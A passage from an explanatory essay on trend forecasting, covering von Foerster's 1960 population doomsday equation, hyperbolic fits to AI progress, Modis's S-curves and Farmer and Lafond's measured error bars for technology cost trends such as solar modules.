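Kremer also tested the theory by comparing regions that had been isolated from each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect them, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Four regions are a tiny sample, and they differed in many ways besides size, but the ranking fits a prediction that curve fitting alone would not have produced.

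The argument depends on two claims, that more people produce more ideas and that better technology produces more people. Either can fail without the other. For example, the second would fail if societies used the gains from technology to become richer instead of more populous, but the first could still hold.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BCE. He estimated from the data how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and he added random shocks. A run of good shocks enlarges the economy, which raises its growth rate and brings forward the date when output reaches infinity, while bad shocks delay it. The model therefore gives a probability distribution of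 dates, with a median of 2047.

Giving a range of dates is much more honest than naming a particular Friday. But the range covers only the uncertainty that exists if a single relation between size and growth holds for twelve thousand years. If that relation has changed, as it did for population, the whole range can be wrong. Roodman didn't take the infinity literally either.

### Ahead of schedule

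Mathematicians and demographers attacked the doomsday paper in letters to *Science*, calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The replies defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. They appeared under all three authors' names, but MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that he had written them alone.

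The exchange continued into April 1962, when the three authors published *'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies* in *Science*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation based on stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper mixed the two. Its subtitle was a projection, with an explicit "if", but the authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

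Later checks of the equation were favorable. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two published in *Science*: James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* in 1975 and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in 1987. The table compares the published formula with rounded mid-year population figures.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth needed to stay on the curve |
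|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% |

For about three decades, the real population was larger than the formula predicted, which suggested that doomsday would come slightly early. According to SciTechDaily, the population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The formula's out-of-sample test lasted three times as long as the one Moore's first forecast passed. The formula also did better than professional forecasters. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that conventional projections "repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s".

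The mechanism had failed much earlier. The theory was that the growth rate rises with the population, but the growth rate peaked at slightly over 2% a year in the 1960s. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak to the early 1960s and says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

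The forecast continued to look accurate for about thirty years after its central assumption had stopped being true, partly because the population began the period about 7% above the curve and then grew faster than the curve required during the 1960s. Growth had to be too slow for many years before that lead disappeared. In 1987, the population was still above the curve, even though the curve required growth of 2.5% a year and rising, while actual growth was below 2% and well past its peak.

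Checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem sooner than checking the total, but it still would have taken time. A few years of slower growth could have been a temporary dip, and Cohen points out that nobody in 1960 knew the peak was so close.

The second part of Kremer's argument stopped holding. Technology kept improving, but families became smaller as people grew richer and women gained more control over how many children they had. The birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960, about the cut von Foerster and his students had asked for. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone extrapolating from Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

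Doomsday passed quietly. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked it with a conference in Vienna. The world's population was about 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science. Yakovenko gives 8.06 billion for mid-2023, which implies growth of roughly 0.9% a year since then, though the two figures may come from slightly different series. The curve required about 99% a year by November 2025.

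### A peak instead of an infinity

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, has fitted the hyperbola again using population data up to 2023. He plots 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If k is 1, a hyperbola becomes a straight line on this plot, and t0 is the date when the line reaches zero. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, about three years later than the date calculated in 1960.

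The same line doesn't fit the earlier data, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Up to 1700, population followed a much slower curve of the same general type, which reaches infinity in 3130. Fitting the data from before 1700 instead of after it therefore changes the date by 1,100 years. The earlier curve also undermines the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, at least if she had used modern estimates of past population. Yakovenko attributes the change in growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which nobody could have predicted from the population figures of 1600.

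The date also depends on k, because a larger k can compensate for a later t0. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted the model to data up to 2000 using three doomsday years, and the best k was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. *End of the world in 2026*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, finds that a t0 of around 2100 also gives a reasonable fit if k is 1.17. The 1960 margin of five and a half years greatly understated how far the date could move.

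After 2000, the points for 1/N rise above the straight line. To follow them, Yakovenko replaces the distance to t0 in the formula with a quantity that never quite reaches zero:

N(t) = C / √((t0 − t)² + τ²)

With t0 = 2030 and τ = 32 years, the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of reaching infinity. It fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but the peak comes from the formula, which doesn't include births, deaths or ages. Yakovenko took the formula from quantum physics, where it describes two energy levels that approach each other without crossing. He notes that 2040 and 2050 would also fit the data up to 2000, and that only this particular way of rounding off the infinity rules them out.

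The formula is symmetrical, so the population has to fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. That is an average loss of about 1.1% a year worldwide. By comparison, Japan, the usual example of a shrinking country, is losing 0.77% a year, according to Nautilus.

The early evidence is against this curve. By late 2026, it has population growth slowing to about 0.3% a year, a third of the rate implied by the recent figures. The population of 8.3 billion is already above the predicted maximum, though part of the excess may arise because the curve was fitted to World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. The UN expects about 10 billion people by 2100.

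### The singularity on a Tuesday

Forecasters now apply curves of this type to AI. Some have fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons, and the scenario *AI 2027* used a superexponential curve. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a half-joking blog post from February, follows von Foerster in naming a specific day, in this case 18 July 2034. The post includes a countdown and claims precision to the millisecond.

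Pedersen started with five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow
- the share of code written by Copilot, a programming assistant

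For each measure, Pedersen fitted a hyperbola with many different values of t0. If a series curves towards infinity, the fit should be best at some finite date and get worse on either side. If the series is closer to a straight line, the fit keeps improving as t0 moves further away, because a short stretch of a hyperbola far from t0 is almost straight. The best-fitting date is then the latest one the analyst tried.

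Of the five series, only the count of "emergent" papers had a best date. Pedersen used that series alone to set the date, which is the weak point of the method. An analyst who tries several series and keeps only those that point to a finite date will get a date whenever one of them happens to curve upwards. Counts of papers on a fashionable subject can easily do that for a few years. When Pedersen removed this series in a sensitivity check, the date jumped to the edge of the search range.

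Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement fairly describes the one series that curved, but the other four don't show that machines are improving at a constant rate. Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never have approached infinity. The Copilot series has only two points, and any hyperbola of this type can pass through both.

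On 11 February, Pedersen corrected three of the MMLU scores and reran the fit. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because it did not depend on the scores.

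## The case that exponential growth is the start of an S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecasting consultant, thinks that people who extend exponentials are mistaking the early part of an S-curve for the whole. He argues that a curve is only worth extending if it follows a natural law, and that the law of growth is the logistic function. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimates that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data in 22 years.

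### Why a limited resource bends the curve

The S-curve is the solution of an equation for the speed of growth:

dX/dt = a × X × (1 − X/M)

One of Modis's examples is rabbits in a fenced field. Their percentage growth rate is a(1 − X/M), where X is the number of rabbits, M is the number the field can feed, and a is the growth rate when food is unlimited. The bracket is the share of the field's capacity still unused. While there are few rabbits, it is close to 1 and the population grows almost exponentially, at nearly the full rate a. As the rabbits multiply, they compete for grass and the growth rate falls. It is half of a at half capacity and zero at M.

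A new product can spread in the same way. Each buyer brings in others, but fewer people are left to persuade as more own the product. Modis wants a forecaster to identify a "species" that multiplies and a limited niche that its members compete for. He also accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as evidence that the law applies, which is a much weaker test.

Modis's best technological example is American oil. He finds that an exponential fits total production since 1859 about as well as an S-curve does until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of its eventual ceiling. After that, the exponential fits worse and worse, while the S-curve keeps fitting. An analyst in 1951 would have had 92 years of data that fit an exponential well, and would have made a badly wrong forecast by extending it.

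Modis also fitted an S-curve to American AIDS data up to 1988, at a time when some people feared that the disease threatened the survival of the species. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the next ten years of data confirmed that ceiling. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the old figures had changed by up to 80% when Modis returned to the series ten years later.

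S-curve forecasters can explain data that depart from the curve without giving up the theory. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) calls shale oil a "mutation" with its own S-curve. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a page of extracts from Modis's 1992 book, includes his view that deviations should make forecasters question how they used the model, not the model itself. If forecasters follow that rule, almost no result could count against the theory. Growth can also slow without following a logistic curve. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out that the logistic is not a universal model even for growth that has a ceiling.

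### What a high R² leaves open

Kurzweil reports R², the square of the correlation between the curve and the data, for his exponential fits. Its highest value is 1. Modis objects that a curve can correlate highly with the data without describing it well. For example, a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated because both rise steadily, but neither is a good fit to the other.

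R² is a poor way to choose between two curves that both rise steeply. Suppose an analyst takes a perfect S-curve from a thousandth of its ceiling up to half, and fits an exponential to it on a logarithmic scale. R² is about 0.997, even though the growth rate has halved by the end, because the bend is small compared with the 500-fold rise in the data.

Modis prefers chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between curve and data after dividing each gap by the uncertainty of the measurement. A lower value means a better fit. Kurzweil had treated inflation-adjusted American GDP as exponential, but Modis gets 1,112 for an S-curve and 3,250 for an exponential. He concludes that GDP had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that its growth rate would fall progressively from 2013.

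The criticism of R² is right, but the GDP result is weaker than the threefold difference suggests. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve can never fit worse than the best exponential. Chi-square also depends on the uncertainty of each data point, which Modis concedes forecasters can generally only estimate roughly. The slowdown also hasn't happened. Real GDP grew by about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with about 1.8% a year in the decade before, which included a deep recession.

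### How much growth is left after the "knee"

Kurzweil wrote that several technologies were approaching the knee of their exponentials. Modis takes the knee to be the point where growth starts to seriously affect society, and asks how far below the S-curve's ceiling it usually lies.

For the upper limit, he compares an S-curve with the exponential it starts out as. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve, and he thinks most people would agree that the two have clearly diverged. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below 13% of its ceiling and have at least a sevenfold rise left.

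For the lower limit he argues that anything below about 10% of its final size is too small to matter much, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He supports this with three cases:

- American oil production had reached 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport.
- World population was at 8% of its ceiling when the population explosion began.
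- Transistors per chip were at 12.5% of their ceiling in 2012, if three more doublings remained.

If the knee of the curve falls between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, growth after the knee is limited to a factor of 7 to 14, or roughly one order of magnitude. Kurzweil's threshold for the Singularity was 17 orders of magnitude above a 2005 personal computer, so on this estimate computing would level off far below it.

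The whole argument depends on the lower limit, which is fragile. The chip figure is based on an assumed ceiling, which it is supposed to help establish. In his 2006 review, Modis had expected five more doublings, which put the knee at about 3%. He had also considered 1950 as the start of the population explosion, which put the knee at 28%. His estimate of the remaining growth was "less than 100" in 2006 and shrank by a factor of seven over the next six years, without much new evidence. More fundamentally, a technology affects society through what it can already do, which has no fixed relation to how much further it can improve.

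Kurzweil argues that when one technology's S-curve levels off, a new technology takes over. Modis answers that these small S-curves add up to a larger one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and together the bursts trace one S-curve. He calculates that the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. If successive products have ever shorter lives, the technology behind them may be nearing its limit.

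He applied this to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared. Vista lasted 57% as long, and he expected 53% for Windows 7, so he judged Windows technology to be 69% to 80% exhausted. But Windows 10 lasted six years, longer than XP, which means that XP did not mark the middle of the large curve.

The idea of a larger S-curve is still sound, because every chain of technologies must end somewhere. But Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a ceiling. The two men disagree about how high it is, and only measuring it could settle that.

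### How well a partial curve fixes its ceiling

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to estimate how uncertain a fitted S-curve is. They generated points along known S-curves, added random errors, fitted a new S-curve to part of each series and compared it with the original. Their tables give the likely error in the ceiling for different amounts of noise and different shares of the curve.

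When the data cover at least half the curve and the error on each point is below 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, at 90% confidence (Modis later gave 95%). When Modis applied the study to world population, with data covering only 23% of the curve, the error could reach 75% at 90% confidence. Within that range, population growth could be almost over or have more than a sevenfold rise still to come.

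An S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate early on because it barely affects the curve there. When the curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, doubling the ceiling would raise the curve at that point by only about 5%, which 10% errors in the data can easily hide. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier demonstrates this by fitting noisy points from a single S-curve. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong with more than 40 points in the steep middle section. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off.

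These are favourable tests, since the data came from a logistic. A real series may follow some other curve, or several in succession. Modis fits an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, whereas his fit to twentieth-century data levels off at around 9 billion. (He also describes the longer curve as 23% complete, which can't be right, as six billion people are only 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.) He reconciles the two ceilings by suggesting that further S-curves might follow the present one. That is possible, but then the present curve's ceiling is little guide to the final limit.

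Modis also warns that every fitting program tends to underestimate the ceiling. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He calls this bad luck and notes that it was within the expected error.

Anyone who predicts that an exponential is about to level off is therefore also forecasting a date, usually from the part of the curve that contains the least information about the ceiling. The S-curves that forecasters have fitted to METR's time horizons have the same problem. It is much safer to claim that growth must end than to estimate when, and Modis's own record supports this.

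### The slowdowns that Modis dated

Modis made most of these forecasts in 2012, carrying some over from earlier papers. The last column uses rounded figures for later years.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | Less than eightfold growth left, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | About 18-fold growth by 2021 |
| Internet users in the US | Ceiling already reached, at 72% of the population | About 90% by 2022 |
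| Internet users in the EU | Little growth beyond 67% | About 90% by 2022 |
| Internet users elsewhere | From 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | About 60% by 2022 |
| Next historical milestone | 2033 | 2023, by Modis's own count |

Modis cited Intel's Poulson processor, before its release in 2012, as evidence for an S-curve and against exponential growth. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. Doubling every two years would have given about 70 billion, which is much closer to the real figure than Modis's ceiling of 25 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the exponential, because Apple's chip includes graphics circuits that Intel's lacked. Growth may still stop by the late 2020s, but transistor counts have already passed his ceiling.

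He expected Africa, China and India to gain many more internet users eventually, but thought they would first need infrastructure and education, and predicted a decade of slow growth before a new S-curve began. That slowdown did not happen. He was wrong even about the US and the EU, where the curve appeared closest to its ceiling.

His forecast of historical milestones did better. It uses data that he had collected himself and that Kurzweil also used for some of his opening charts. Modis grouped lists of turning points into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which he dates to 1995. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change is

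change = importance / years until the next milestone

so milestones that come closer together bring more change. He fitted both curves to these values, using the number of the milestone in place of the date. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 it had one arriving every six days. The S-curve put the fastest change in the 1990s and the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

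*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk, reports that no milestone had appeared in 25 years but keeps both forecast dates. It suggests that AI might be part of the 2033 milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early. He now expects the next one between 2050 and 2052.

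The S-curve clearly did better than the exponential here, though Modis decides what counts as a milestone. The slowdown has not yet appeared. The 28 years from the internet to AI are the shortest gap in the series, after gaps of 50 and 45 years, and the S-curve had predicted 38. The new fit moves the peak from the 1990s to about three-quarters of the way from the internet milestone to AI, and predicts that later gaps will lengthen to about 29, 40 and 71 years.

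## The case for extending trends with measured error bars

Debecker and Modis used simulated data to estimate how large the errors in a fitted S-curve can be. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used real data to do the same for exponential trends. They made thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only data from before the forecast date, and compared them with what happened. They argue that an analyst can extend a trend without knowing what drives it, as long as the forecast's error bars match the size of forecast errors for other technologies.

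### A line to return to, or none

Costs never fall exactly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster has to assume something about the deviations. The usual method is to fit a line to y, the logarithm of cost:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and e_t is the deviation in year t. Each year's deviation is independent of the last, so if a materials shortage pushes the cost far above the line this year, the model's forecast for next year is still on the line.

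The random walk that Farmer and Lafond use starts each year from the previous year's cost instead:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here n_t is the year's shock. Writing the equation out from year 0 shows why shocks accumulate:

y_t = y_0 + μt + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t

A shock from year 3 still affects the cost in year 30, so the cost does not tend to return to a fixed trend line. In the fitted-line model, each year's cost depends only on the trend and that year's deviation from it.

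The two models also start their forecasts from different costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009. More expensive materials had pushed the cost up for several years by then, so their forecast drops sharply in its first year as the model returns the cost to the line. A random walk would have started from the high 2009 cost and fallen at the average rate.

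Most cost records are too short for standard statistical tests to show which model suits a particular technology. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

### How the error grows

To forecast h years ahead with the random walk, an analyst takes the latest value of y and adds h times the average yearly change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last values in the record. The values in between affect the volatility, K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

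Dividing the forecast error by K makes a volatile technology comparable with a steady one. The expected square of this scaled error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent one, and the variances of independent shocks add up.

The h²/m term arises because the analyst has to estimate the average change. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the same error is repeated in every year of the forecast, so the total error from this source is proportional to h and its square to h². The factor in front allows for estimating K as well. It is close to 1 for a long record but doubles the result when m is 5.

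Future shocks and uncertainty about the average rate of change contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast horizon, h, is as long as the historical record. Over shorter horizons, future shocks contribute more, and the error grows roughly with the square root of h. Over longer horizons, uncertainty about the average contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to h.

Suppose a cost has fallen by 0.10 log units a year (about 10%) for 20 years, with a yearly volatility of 0.15, and an analyst wants to forecast the next 20 years:

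19/17 × (20 + 400/20) ≈ 44.7

Multiplying the square root, 6.7, by 0.15 gives a standard error of about 1.0 log units, or a factor of 2.7. The central forecast is a cost of 14% of its present level, with a range of 5% to 37% at one standard error either way.

If the threshold is 14%, the central forecast crosses it in 20 years. At 0.10 log units a year, an error of 1.0 log units equals ten years of progress, so the date is uncertain by roughly ten years either way. A more careful calculation makes the range lopsided, because the error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The lower edge of the range reaches the threshold after about 13 years, and the upper edge after about 36.

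The table compares this with a fitted line whose yearly deviations also have a standard deviation of 0.15. Dividing each error by 0.10 converts it to years of progress.

| Years ahead | Standard error, random walk | In years of progress | Standard error, fitted line | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 6 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
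| 40 | 1.74 | 17 | 0.31 | 3.1 |

An analyst who trusts the fitted line would claim to know a date 40 years away to within about three years. Much of a crossing date's apparent precision can come from assuming that the technology always returns to its trend.

### Six thousand forecasts from the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the result against later data. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The list includes transistors, DNA sequencing and solar modules, as well as beer, milk and many industrial chemicals.

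For each possible starting year, they estimated each technology's average change and volatility from just six years of data, then forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Such a short record makes for poor forecasts, but they wanted many errors to compare with the formula. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool the errors for products as different as memory chips and milk.

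The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for the strength of this carry-over, and a value of 0.63 made the predicted errors match the real ones. In the invented example, this raises the standard error from 1.0 to about 1.4 log units. An error of that size is a factor of nearly four in the cost, or about 14 years of progress.

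The adjustment is a weak spot. When they estimated the carry-over from each cost record and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which they rejected after testing as too low to explain the errors. So they set the overall width of the error bars using the same errors the bars are meant to predict. The better evidence is that one carry-over value works at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty, and that the pooled errors follow the predicted distribution.

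Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as expected if each technology has a stable average rate of progress. But at long horizons, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead, and few records are long enough to measure it beyond that. It is still weak evidence for the view that exponentials flatten.

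A forecast date ten years away is about as uncertain for a technology improving by 50% a year as for one improving by 10%. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with volatility roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A given error in cost shifts the date by fewer years when the trend is faster, but the errors are larger by almost the same proportion.

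### What happened to solar prices

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, excluding installation. The invented example borrows its rate and volatility from their solar estimates, though they had 33 yearly changes instead of 20. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They put the chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

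They also showed how to forecast when one technology will undercut another. They imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, on average, stayed at that price. They forecast that solar had an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024. Making the competitor's price more volatile widened the range of possible dates but didn't move that midpoint.

Real solar module prices have fallen faster than the central forecast. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost of modules at about 26 cents per watt in 2020 dollars, or roughly 23 cents in 2013 dollars, compared with a central forecast of 30 cents. The gap is only about a third of a standard error. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports a 75% fall since 2017, which would take nearly 14 years at the forecast rate.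 PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that module prices dropped dramatically between 2022 and 2025, then stayed roughly level into early 2026.

These comparisons are approximate because price series differ in what they cover. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), for instance, joins three sources and uses European prices from 2010 on.

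Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of this kind have typically kept renewable costs inside their 95% ranges. Official projections have a worse record, having repeatedly underestimated solar power. But staying inside the range is not a demanding test when the range for 2030 runs from an eighth of the central forecast to eight times it. The yearly results also amount to nearly a single trial, because shocks accumulate and a price below the forecast one year will probably be below it the next. The pooled test on 53 technologies is much stronger evidence.

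The recent levelling-off in costs could be the start of a lasting change, which the random-walk model handles badly. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the average cost of solar electricity at $44 per megawatt-hour. In the foreword, the agency's director-general writes that costs "have begun to stabilise" as the technology matures, and that they will fall more slowly up to 2035. The model treats a flat year as an ordinary shock. After 33 years of falling by 10% a year, one flat year lowers the estimated rate of decline only to 9.7%, so a forecaster who relies on the model would be slow to notice the change.

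### Wright's law

So far the cost has depended only on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying the cost of aircraft, proposed that it depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^ω

Under Wright's law, unit cost equals Bx^ω, where x is cumulative production, B is a constant and ω is negative. Every doubling of cumulative production therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω at −0.38 for solar modules, or a cut of 23% per doubling.

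A government can use subsidies to bring the crossing date forward if making more panels makes them cheaper, but not if their cost falls by a fixed percentage a year regardless of how many are made.

Nagy and colleagues compared six such laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. The six were Wright's law, a steady exponential fall over time (which they call Moore's law), a law based on yearly production, a version of Wright's law with a year's delay, and two combinations. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. The combination of Moore's and Wright's laws matched past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final ranking. The other differences between laws were small. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

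The engineer Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two leading laws would be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same time, so a fixed percentage cut in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage cut per year. The two laws match closely for solar modules. Their cumulative production grew by 0.318 log units a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Cost fell by 0.38 log units for each log unit of cumulative production, which implies a fall of 0.121 log units a year. Lafond and colleagues got the same figure when they estimated the yearly fall directly from the dates.

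Yearly fluctuations in production should help separate the laws, but adding up all past production smooths most of them away. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. If production grows by 10% a year with 10% volatility, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%, so the total grows at a nearly constant rate.

They repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, this time letting shocks accumulate in both models. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster has. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

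Data in which production did not grow exponentially could settle the matter, but the database has too few examples. Even a strong link between cost and production would not prove that production causes the savings, because people also buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Wartime data partly avoids this problem, since armies order weapons for reasons other than price. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War which found that extra demand pushed prices down, as Wright's law implies, but that a simple exponential trend predicted prices about equally well.

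Solar power will eventually provide a test of whether a time trend or Wright's law forecasts costs better. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if their capacity kept growing at present rates. Growth has to slow before then, and the two forecasts will diverge when it does. A time trend puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, combined with plausible deployment scenarios, gives $12 to $15. That gap is still small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

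A forecaster who uses Wright's law to predict a date must also extrapolate production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, projects that the price of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This assumes that the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. The starting year matters because launch costs began to fall faster for each doubling of payload around 2010, so the study adds scenarios based on payload growth over the last 10 and 30 years.

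### Missing failures and sudden breaks

The error bars are only as reliable as the sample of technologies used to calculate them. Technologies with long cost records are mostly ones that succeeded, because nobody collects 30 years of prices for a product that never found a market. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a "strong sample bias" because they came from published examples of falling costs.

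Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping the 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly. This was reasonable for studying improvement, but they relied on the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Nuclear electricity was among the technologies dropped. Its costs rose by about 13% a year over the 20 years of data, and experts had underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for decades. The published error bars leave out such cases, which a forecaster needs to count when judging whether a promising new technology will get cheaper.

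About three-quarters of the remaining 53 series are chemicals, many of them from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those records stop just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the price of the raw materials. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half the technologies at random, but a random cut can't correct a bias that most of the series share.

The model also assumes that each technology keeps the same average rate of change. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the rate clearly changed at several points in their data. They didn't model these changes, but their measured errors include the effects, so the error bars allow for changes about as large and as frequent as those in the sample. In the invented example, if the trend stopped completely today, the 20-year forecast would be wrong by 2.0 log units, or two standard errors on the plain formula. An error that large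 is unlikely but well within what the model allows.

Error bars measured from a smoother record give less protection against a stop in the trend. With a volatility of 0.03 instead of 0.15, the same stop would be ten standard errors from the forecast, so it would be practically impossible under the model. But the record may be smooth only because whatever could stop the trend hasn't happened yet.

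A trend can also bend when the trends in its parts don't change. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of onshore wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, and everything else needed to build the wind farm, which hasn't become cheaper. They think larger turbines are harder to install, which has cancelled out the savings from builders' experience. As turbines get cheaper, the rest makes up more of the total, so they expect wind power still to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to approach a floor of about $35, whereas an exponential fitted to the total cost would eventually fall below that floor.

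The floor is uncertain. Dardour and colleagues report a global average of $33 for new onshore wind in 2025, which is already below it. Their average is probably not comparable with IRENA's, since IRENA weights its figure and Chinese turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones. Wind is currently cheaper than solar in IRENA's figures, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find it slightly more expensive.

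## Whether the data can show which curve is right

Modis expected a ceiling and Kurzweil a singularity from similar data, which is possible because the early part of an S-curve is so close to an exponential. The formula for the logistic curve gives the exact gap. Write u for a(t − t_m), which is negative before the inflection point and positive after it. The S-curve is then M / (1 + e^(−u)), and the exponential it starts out as is M × e^u. Dividing one by the other gives

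S-curve / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^u) = 1 − f

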